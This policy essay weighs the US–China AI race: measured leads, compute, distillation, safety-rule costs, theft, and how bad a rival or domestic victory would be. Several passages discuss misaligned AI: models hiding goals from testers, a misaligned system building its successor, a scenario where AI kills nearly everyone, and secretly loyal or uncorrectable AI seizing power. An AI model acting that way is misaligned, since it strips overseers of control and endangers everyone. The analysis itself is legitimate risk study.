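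The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on it, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Epoch's independent average is close to CAISI's figure, which might otherwise be suspect because CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors.

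Reports that the gap between American and Chinese AI has nearly vanished usually measure it in test scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a similar finding by Bloomberg Intelligence in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a benchmark called LiveBench. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because many months of progress may add only a few points if the best models are all near the top of a test. A country deciding whether it can safely delay needs to know how long its rival will take to catch up, which can't be read from a percentage gap in scores.

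People can judge a lead before they have much evidence, as happened with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after K3's release in July, when K3 had beaten the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared six days later. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploit writing, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, so K3 could have been closer in other fields. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of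 six.

All these estimates date a model from its public release, which probably makes the American lead look too small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The adjustment is a guess, but it matters for the race argument because an intelligence explosion would begin with the models inside the laboratories.

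### Computing power and borrowed progress

The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If capabilities grow with computing power as they have in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months.

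The measured gap is only about half that. The Institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and estimates that this shortens China's lag by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is larger, because Chinese laboratories can also read about techniques that Americans have already shown to work and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an older example of how fast ideas spread. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

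The 6.5 months is much less certain than the gap itself, since the evidence on distillation is scarce. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He also thinks that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write the data if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as uneven, with very large boosts in some skills. If Beren is right, Chinese progress would continue with fewer American models to learn from, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead by more than ChinaTalk expects.

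American companies are now trying to stop the practice. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic has seen early evidence of a 90–99% fall in the data distillers can harvest. But anyone who uses a model to write software can still see the code it produces and the sequence of actions it takes, and Chinese developers can train on those. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that such defences, along with tighter rules on renting chips abroad, could widen the gap to nine months. The gap could also shrink if Chinese hardware improves. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's technology for linking chips still carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's, but that Chinese hardware is catching up.

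### What a delay costs

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A country that stops all development while its rival carries on at the same speed loses a month of its lead for each month it stops. Most proposed safety measures would reduce the lead by far less than a complete stop would.

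In November 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the main American safety bills, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. The bills would require the biggest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

He estimated that testing would cost a large company $25 million a year, based on his estimates of the annual budgets of two non-profits that do similar work, METR ($5 million) and Apollo Research ($15 million). He expected the next flagship model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would be about 0.1% of the total. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1% instead. He added another 1% for the rules that safety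 advocates were likely to seek next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. Together, these would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

If each further multiplication of computing power buys the same amount of time, his rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years lets us convert these figures into lost lead:

| Change | Remaining advantage | Lead lost |
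|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten such rules add 10% each | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |
| Chip sales to China cut the advantage to 2 times | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row is based on the Institute for Progress's projection of the effects of freer exports of advanced chips. Alexander uses it to argue that people who worry about losing the race should care far more about chip exports than about safety rules. The third row shows the limit of his argument. He accepts that a long series of burdensome rules could tip a close race, but thinks nobody is proposing such a series.

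The estimate is rough, but the conclusion about these bills would hold even if it were several times too low. It is of little use for judging other rules, though. Alexander excludes laws such as the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which requires organisations that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Such a law slows the adoption of AI throughout the economy, an effect that extra training costs don't measure. He also leaves out a pause, noting that most people who want one want it to be mutual. And a rule that made a developer wait three months before training a new model would set the developer back about three months, however much computing power it had.

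So he has shown that some caution has almost no downside, but not that the downside of slowing down alone is small. Rules with a small downside don't need to reduce the risk much to be worthwhile. In the base case of the break-even calculation, rules that take away 1% of the home side's chance of building first are worthwhile if they reduce the misalignment risk from 20% to 19.4%.

ChinaTalk examines two more demanding policies. In the first, the government limits laboratories' resources, for instance by capping their computing power. This would delay them less than it might seem, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that halving American laboratories' computing power would set them back a little over three months. That would remove nearly half of the measured gap if Chinese laboratories kept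 borrowing as much as before, though they would also have less to borrow. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Under the second policy, laboratories keep building models but hold each one back longer for testing. If learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months, Chinese companies get the models they learn from about six months later. The gap between the two countries' released models would look smaller, but the gap between the best models they have built might stay the same or even grow.

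### How theft can erase a lead

All these calculations assume that the rival has to build its own models. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. If China stole the best American model today, a seven-month lag could immediately fall to almost nothing. China would still need chips to run the model and train its successor, so the American advantage in computing power would gradually restore some of the lead, though there might not be time for that in a fast intelligence explosion.

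A measured lead depends on security, because a rival that steals the models can erase it. A developer that plans to pause at a critical moment may have already lost the lead it is counting on. Theft also weakens the case for racing. If the rival can copy whatever American laboratories build, moving faster mostly gives the rival better models sooner.

Supporters of racing and supporters of caution both want strong security, as Aschenbrenner's proposals show. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. He thinks this is one reason safety rules might lengthen the American lead overall. But a reporting requirement does not guarantee good security, and keeping out a determined state would probably take much more.

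### What the extra time buys

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Answering the question requires estimating how much safer a given delay would make AI, as well as measuring the lead.

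No benchmark measures how much slowing down AI development reduces the risk that humans lose control of AI. Researchers can compare two models by giving them the same test, but they can't run the same year with and without a delay and compare the outcomes.

Many supporters of racing claim that alignment research needs frontier models. If so, a delay may achieve little, because the most dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems, and researchers studying today's models would then be working on the wrong problem. This is plausible, but it is mainly an objection to pausing early. Aschenbrenner's plan already allows for it by saving the delay for a later stage.

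Holding models back before release avoids part of this objection, because the company's safety researchers have the frontier model and more time to examine it. But an unreleased model can still do harm. As ChinaTalk observes, a model that writes software well can help build its own successor. If such a model is misaligned, the most serious damage might happen before release.

Testing for known dangers doesn't take long. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took one week. Those tests measured dangerous skills and safeguards against misuse, and a model that hides its goals would be harder to assess. Still, a delay of weeks is probably enough to find some problems. Fixing them could take far longer, and nobody knows how long.

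People who expect a lot from a few months of concentrated work usually have in mind a pause late in AI development. By then a developer might be able to run a very large number of AI researchers and move most of its computing power from building better models to making the current ones safe. It could then do more research in a month than it does now in a year. But it would be relying on systems that might be misaligned, so people would have to check the work at human speed. Checking a proposed solution may be much easier than finding one, but how much easier is one of the main disagreements among alignment researchers.

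Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out what developers could do with different amounts of time. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C the leading company uses up its own lead of two to nine months, then makes a possibly "janky" handover of further work to AI systems. In Plan D the company makes no such commitment, and only a small team inside it works on the problem, with a limited share of the company's computing power. The framework reflects Greenblatt's judgement of what is feasible at each level of political support.

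A measured lead of seven months over China fits Plan C but is too short for Plan B. ChinaTalk thinks America would lead by 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow it, but even that would be barely enough for Plan B. Plan C, however, relies on the lead of a single company, and that company's nearest rival may be American. According to Mantell and Stewart, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch's index in October 2026. If either company had stopped for seven months, the other would have gone ahead long before any Chinese company did. America can use its lead for safety work only if its leading companies slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them.

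*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts a decision about whether to use a short lead to slow down. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of a fictional American company's advanced model. By autumn, the company is about two months ahead of its Chinese competitor and has evidence that its newest system is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, they keep using it, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they shut it down, return to an older model they can monitor, bring in outside researchers and take over the computing power of other American companies. They solve alignment in time and stay ahead.

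The scenario usefully describes the choice, but it isn't evidence that two months would be enough, because its writers decided how each ending would turn out. The safer ending also depends on taking over the other companies' computing power. This removes the domestic rivals and speeds up the later work, so the company gets more from its lead than the length of the lead suggests.

We have no measurement of the benefit of slowing down, but we can calculate how large it must be to justify a delay. Suppose the misalignment risk under racing is 30% and the other inputs have their base values. A short delay that takes away a tenth of the home side's chance of building first is worthwhile if it removes at least 18% of the risk. A longer delay that takes away a third of that chance has to remove 82%, which is a lot to expect from a few months of work. But for someone who sets v at 0.8 because they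 consider a safe rival victory much less bad, the longer delay has to remove only 23%.

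## Judging how bad a rival's victory would be

People often choose v, the value of a safe rival win, by instinct, but it is easier to argue about in parts. On a scale where losing control of AI is worth 0 and a safe home win is worth 1, v is close to 0 only if building advanced AI first gives the rival a decisive strategic advantage, the rival uses that advantage to dominate other countries, and the domination lasts.

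Suppose lasting domination is worth 0.1 and a rival victory that falls short of it is worth 0.9, because the home side loses some wealth and influence but otherwise carries on. If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, lasting domination has a 73% chance and v is 0.32. If each step has a 50% chance, lasting domination has a 13% chance and v is 0.80. With the other inputs at their base values, the break-even risk is 39% in the first case and 22% in the second. Two people who think lasting domination would be equally bad can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how likely it is.

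### Whether being first gives a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to speed up military research so much that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how a smaller lead might grow. A country with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better ways to train models, especially once models do much of the research. Better models also speed up work on chips, biotechnology and materials, which extends the lead to other military technologies.

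The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors behind, though that doesn't make the mechanism wrong. More importantly, the paper predicts a continuing contest, with no point at which one side has conclusively won. Its argument gives good reason to think a Chinese lead would be harmful, but much less to think it would be decisive.

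The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very large lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another, because a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it, and America's thousands of extra warheads haven't stopped the Kim regime's weapons programme. If such a large advantage in wealth and weapons achieves so little, Fearon sees no reason why an economy or army improved by AGI would achieve much more.

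To escape this, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. An attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Decoys would make it harder. Even a brilliant AI would have no real data for estimating the chance of success. Hacking the enemy's command systems might disable them for a while, but states can disconnect the most important ones from outside networks.

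Perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because bombs can be delivered in other ways. A frightened state could smuggle small devices into its enemy's cities or leave them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

This is a strong argument against the fear that China would conquer the United States soon after building AGI, but it is less reassuring if AI progress is very fast. Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken a state's existing nuclear forces, and he expects the state to respond by improving them. But submarines take years to build, while an intelligence explosion might take months. He can fairly reply that the attacker also needs time to build factories, produce its new weapons and train people or robots to use them.

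He also sets aside the possibility that an AI could brainwash generals or whole populations, because he thinks almost nothing could be done about it. He argues that people can't have a useful discussion about policy if they may credit AGI with any power that physics allows. Excluding such powers is sensible for a discussion, but it doesn't make them impossible. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be far beyond human understanding should put some weight on capabilities that none of his listed countermeasures would stop.

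Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AGI could help its owner seize territory from them, or marginal territory from a nuclear power. For example, China might use it to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the prize can win even with a weaker army. The United States would presumably accept a very high risk to ensure its own survival, but other countries have to guess how much risk it would accept to ensure theirs.

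A government might also attack first because it wrongly fears that it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Fearon's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that a rival would dominate the world than to expect peace. If war were likely, the value of 0.9 for a rival victory without domination would be too high.

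Espionage and imitation are a separate reason to doubt that the advantage would be decisive. The measured American lead is well under a year, and a spy could erase it. A Chinese lead would probably be even shorter, because the United States would be following close behind with far more computing power. American companies could train on the outputs of Chinese models and download any model whose weights a Chinese company published. A delay might then mean that China builds AGI three to six months after the United States instead of six to twelve. That could still matter, but it is a much smaller change than giving China control of the world.

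The argument from imitation works only if followers can access the leader's work. If the leader kept its models secret and secure during an intelligence explosion, its followers might never catch up. Anthropic says that Chinese companies already seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. But without an intelligence explosion, it is hard to see how the leader could turn a lead of a few months into enough weapons and factories to dominate the world.

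### Whether domination would follow, and whether it would last

A country able to dominate the world might choose not to. Anthropic supports its fears about the Chinese Communist Party with evidence from Xinjiang, where security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to control ethnic minorities. Anthropic also says that China exports such technology, hacks foreign governments and companies, and uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Critics point out that a government can be repressive at home without wanting to rule anyone else. Much of the evidence does concern China's treatment of its own people, and most large states modernise their militaries.

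But a country with a decisive advantage has a reason to dominate others, whatever its ideology. If it lets them catch up, it loses the advantage, and one of them might build a misaligned AI. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to obtain a nonproliferation regime, and a victorious China would have much the same reason to stop other countries from building superintelligence. China could do that without governing them, however. A world in which it forbade dangerous AI but otherwise left people alone would be much better than extinction.

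The argument that domination would be permanent starts with how dictatorships have ended. In some, soldiers refused to shoot or officials changed sides. In others, the ruler died and his heirs fought each other, a foreign power won a war, or the economy became so weak that the government had to bargain with its own people.

A government with reliable superintelligence might be able to prevent the things that bring down authoritarian governments. Anthropic, like Aschenbrenner, argues that powerful AI may free such governments from their dependence on human enforcers. AI systems could monitor everyone continuously, which no secret police has enough staff to do, and they could go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. If machines did all the work, strikes would achieve nothing and the government would no longer need educated citizens. If the government had a decisive advantage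 over other countries, no foreign power could help the opposition. Every later generation would then live under rules that a few people had chosen in the first years of advanced AI. Someone who cares about those generations could reasonably consider this almost as bad as extinction.

This is the best reason for a low v, but it depends on the AI interpreting its orders correctly for centuries, in circumstances nobody had foreseen, and never falling into the hands of a rival faction. A safe win doesn't guarantee either, since it means only that humans control the AI when they win. Regimes also change from within, as China did after Mao, when the same party stayed in power but abandoned much of his economic system. A 90% chance that domination would last therefore seems too high, but 1% seems too low, because AI could remove many of the usual causes of change.

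### Comparing the rival with the home side as it is

The break-even formula assigns a value of 1 to a safe victory by the home country, but this is only a convention. AI that could keep a foreign dictator in power could also keep an American one in power.

Fearon cites a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. A head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project might instead create an AI workforce loyal to one person. That loyalty might be very hard to detect, and the AI might also control armies of robots and drones.

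Such a coup could also end in loss of control. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the forum version of the report, argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. So a home victory that looks safe at the time may still carry some misalignment risk.

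Power can become concentrated without anyone planning a coup. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers whether AGI could concentrate the global economy so radically that democratic institutions break down. Carvalho calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging outcome) and also thinks it possible that AI brings abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

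Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts whether existing institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he completely rejects a democracy using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against its own citizens, and proposes new laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent it. He accepts the same tools against autocratic adversaries. The distinction makes sense in principle, but it will be hard to enforce. A government that has built these tools for use abroad could also use them at home, and the law helps only if somebody can still make the government obey it.

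We can include this danger by dividing the value of a rival victory by the true value of a home victory, with losing control still at 0. Suppose a home victory has a 20% chance of ending in lasting domination by a domestic faction, which is worth 0.1, and is otherwise worth 1. Its true value is then 0.82. If a rival victory is worth 0.32, v rises to 0.39 and the break-even risk falls from 39% to 36%. If the chance of domestic tyranny is 50%, v is 0.58 and the break-even risk is 30%. So the danger at home has to be quite large before it changes the answer. It could matter more in deciding how to race, since a government project would give a few people a great deal of power.

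People on AI risk forums have long disagreed about whether a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one. Those who think so point to the scale of repression in Xinjiang, and to American courts, elections and newspapers, which might stop a power grab or correct a bad policy before it became permanent. Their opponents answer that the president and a small number of officials or executives would control an American superintelligence, not "democracy", and that people who reach such positions tend to want power. Some also expect China to share the wealth from AI more equally, though others doubt it because Xi Jinping has criticised generous welfare states.

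The best argument for preferring an American victory is that American voters can replace their leaders. This argument holds even if the people in office are bad, but only if elections keep working after the government has AGI. An election due in three years wouldn't help if one person could seize lasting control within months.

### Human domination compared with an AI takeover

Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that rule by a bad human would be worse than losing control to an AI, though most people assume the opposite. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, he observes that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AI to be kind and can monitor it much more closely. He also considered the models available at the time more patient, honest and selfless than people.

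But an AI that seizes power isn't a typical AI, since its training has clearly failed in some way. Davidson suggests that the failure might mainly concern corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and that the AI might still have fairly good values. He also expects the people most likely to take over the world to be more ruthless than average. They might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely of an AI. He concedes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity and not kindness, so an AI that took over might fill the future with things of no value to people.

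Commenters replying to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong dispute this extrapolation from current models. One points out that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals different from those their trainers intended, so a victorious AI could have goals incompatible with human survival. Human rulers usually want other people to exist, if only to be admired or feared by them. As long as people survive, their situation might improve. Another commenter answers that no human has ever had absolute power, and that a dictator with enough AI companions might not need other people at all.

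The possibility of recovery seems the best reason to prefer human rule. Extinction rules it out, while even a very stable tyranny might not last for ever. Davidson's argument also depends on AI training having gone fairly well in the very cases where it failed badly enough for an AI to seize power. Still, he shows that we can't take it for granted that lasting human domination is worth more than 0. The assumption matters most to people who think such domination is likely:

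| Chance of each step towards lasting domination | v if lasting domination is worth 0.1 | v if lasting domination is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 (break-even risk 22%) | 0.66 (break-even risk 27%) |
| 90% | 0.32 (break-even risk 39%) | −0.49 (break-even risk 67%) |

Davidson compares a world takeover by an AI with one by a single person or small group. A rival state's victory could lead to the second kind of takeover, but it doesn't have to. A large ruling party has many members whose interests its leaders have to consider, at least until AI makes those members unnecessary. Accepting Davidson's conclusion therefore doesn't automatically mean giving a Chinese victory a value below 0.

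### National and impartial valuations

A government may count only the interests of its own citizens, while an impartial observer counts everyone's. Suppose both accept the figures in the next table, which are average benefits per person, and the home country has 4% of the world's population.

| Outcome | Home citizens | Everyone else | World average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe home win | 100 | 80 | 81 |
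| Safe rival win | 20 | 60 | 58 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government's v is 20 divided by 100, or 0.2, and its break-even risk is 43%. The impartial observer's v is 58 divided by 81, or about 0.72, which gives a break-even risk of 25%. If the misalignment risk under racing is 30%, the government should race by its own standard, but the impartial observer should want it to slow down. They disagree because the home country's citizens would lose most from a rival's victory, while everyone would lose from an escaped AI.

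Taking an impartial view doesn't always make a rival's victory look better. If the rival would impose a cruel dictatorship on the whole world, reducing everyone else's benefit from its victory from 60 to 10, the impartial v would be only 0.13. The impartial v could also be lower than the national v if nuclear weapons protected the home country but left most others exposed. An impartial observer must also count the rival's own citizens, who would probably live under its AI-enabled repression whether or not it conquered anyone else.

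### When the rival is another company

If two American companies are competing, a victory for either leaves the same government and laws in place. An outsider would usually have little reason to care which company builds a safe AGI first, so v should be close to 1. Each company's shareholders may care a lot, but profits and prestige are not reasons for the public to accept a greater risk of losing control.

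The usual fear about a competing company is that it would be careless. That fear belongs in r, the rival's misalignment risk, and lowering v for the same reason counts it twice. If v is 0.95, the break-even risk is 17% in the base case, 5% if the competitor's misalignment risk is only 5%, and 31% if that risk is 60%. A company that wants to justify racing a domestic competitor therefore needs good evidence that the competitor is more dangerous than the company itself.

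Even if a competitor builds advanced AI safely, its victory could be very bad, because the company's leader might use an obedient AI to escape the law or take over the government. But each company has to consider the same danger from its own leaders. The public can reduce this danger, whichever company finishes first, by requiring outside oversight and making sure that no single executive can secretly change whom an AI obeys.

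## Estimating how cautious the rival is

A rival's caution is how much speed it would give up to lower its own misalignment risk. In the break-even calculation, caution mostly affects r, the chance that the rival, if it builds advanced AI first, loses control of it. People who argue about China's caution are often answering different questions: whether China is trying to build superintelligence at all, whether its leaders and developers take misalignment seriously, or whether they would accept a delay to reduce the danger.

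A country can combine the answers in almost any way. Its government could fear losing control of AI and hurry anyway, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do until it has a safe lead. Its companies could get close to superintelligence while thinking they are building better software tools, which would give them little reason to be careful.

China's aims mostly affect qS, the home side's chance of building first if it slows, while China's willingness to wait affects r. So evidence that China isn't racing doesn't show that it would be careful.

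### Whether China is aiming at superintelligence

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a sceptic. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had called for more development of AI, using a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The believer takes this as a sign that China's leaders had adopted AGI as a goal. The sceptic replies that an article in the party's newspaper soon explained the term as AI that can do many different tasks. The industry ministry did include "AGI" in a funding round, but grouped it with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects aimed at data centres with only 1,024 GPUs (the chips used to train AI), while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

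Official language has since become harder to dismiss. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring pathways towards AGI. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan treats AGI separately from general-purpose models, so the term can no longer simply mean those models. But AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and "explore" is a weak verb in a document full of targets. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close and will transform everything.

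State spending also suggests that China is not making an all-out push for AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk compares this with the $100 billion a year that the American data-centre project Stargate intended to spend. The Chinese money had to cover robotics, new materials and drones as well as chips and AI research. China has run crash programmes before, most famously to build nuclear weapons and a satellite, and Xi Jinping likes to invoke them. But ChinaTalk found no comparable effort for AGI and judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government.

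A believer can answer that American export controls leave China without enough chips for such an effort. A sceptic can reply that China added an estimated 1 million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them among many small, underused clusters. This is good evidence that nobody in Beijing had ordered a concentrated push by then, but it is weaker evidence about late 2026. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Huawei displayed a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips, and it plans to make the system fully available by the end of the year.

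Several Chinese companies do openly aim for AGI. The founder of DeepSeek calls it the company's destination, and the head of Moonshot AI has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba went further in September 2025, when its chief executive, Wu Yongming, announced a path to superintelligence. Under his plan, AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. According to Qian, Wu thinks existing human data can't take AI that far, so it will have to learn from the physical world and upgrade its own training and design.

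Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has a commercial reason to promise a future that needs a lot of it. Still, the company has backed the promise with money, committing about $52 billion to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in the previous ten. Its American competitors were spending far more. Amazon alone spent $78 billion in 2024.

Many leading Chinese scientists, like Wu, think AGI will need experience of the physical world, probably through robots. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring such approaches alongside large models. If these scientists are right, China's route to AGI will be slow, because robots gather experience much more slowly than software does. But Qian also finds Chinese laboratories taking what Americans would call the first steps towards an intelligence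 explosion. In February 2026 the company MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither described this as a step towards self-improving superintelligence. These are the developers' own claims, but they show why counting mentions of AGI is a poor way to measure ambition. A company that automates its research to get cheaper software could still end up building AGI.

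Other observers read China's plans as a race. The forum discussion *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a visitor who met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024 and was struck by their "quiet confidence" that China would keep up in the race for AGI. He said the government had national plans for data centres and domestic chips. China is certainly investing in both, but it would also want them for ordinary economic and military reasons.

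The Chinese government probably isn't racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, since reaching AGI first doesn't seem to be its main goal, though some Chinese companies might like to race. But a country that follows a few months behind the leader for purely commercial reasons might still reach AGI first if the leader stopped.

### Where the race story came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, goes further. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke made the case more briefly in *The Wire China* in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but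 probably inadequate, and that the government wanted AI mainly to move the economy away from low-cost exports. In their view, the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed this with a study of how technology companies have used the story, which one of them described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. A campaign funded by Andreessen's firm later used China to argue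 against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. In its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright rules for training data.

This is strong evidence that the arms-race story has been useful to the companies that tell it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly argues that the story wins American AI firms the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats.

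But the claim that there is a race can be true even if it is profitable to make, so Ó hÉigeartaigh has to rely on the evidence about China to show that the race is a fiction. That evidence supports him better on the government than on the companies. The scarcity of race talk in China also proves little by itself, because a country that depends on foreign chips has good reason not to announce that it wants to overtake the country that controls their supply.

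A national AGI project would be hard to keep secret because it would need enormous amounts of electricity and many of the country's best chips and researchers, and the companies that lost them would notice. Small projects are much easier to hide but also less likely to win. So we can be fairly confident for now that China has no Manhattan Project for AGI, but not that nobody in China is racing.

### Whether China takes misalignment seriously

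The most important Chinese statement about loss of control came in July 2026, when Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". A year earlier, Premier Li Qiang had told the same conference only that society needed a consensus on how to balance development and security, Taipei Times (2025) reported.

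In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati says Xi's speech there contains his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which could be a sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. She isn't sure he means misalignment. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", and they may mean that it obeys the party, resists hackers or runs on Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu, also in the forum, notes that Xi placed safety prominently instead of mentioning it at the end among other topics. She thinks Chinese leaders saw the danger as remote while their models lagged and have more reason to discuss it now that the gap has narrowed. She leaves open whether this is conviction or an attempt to win respect abroad.

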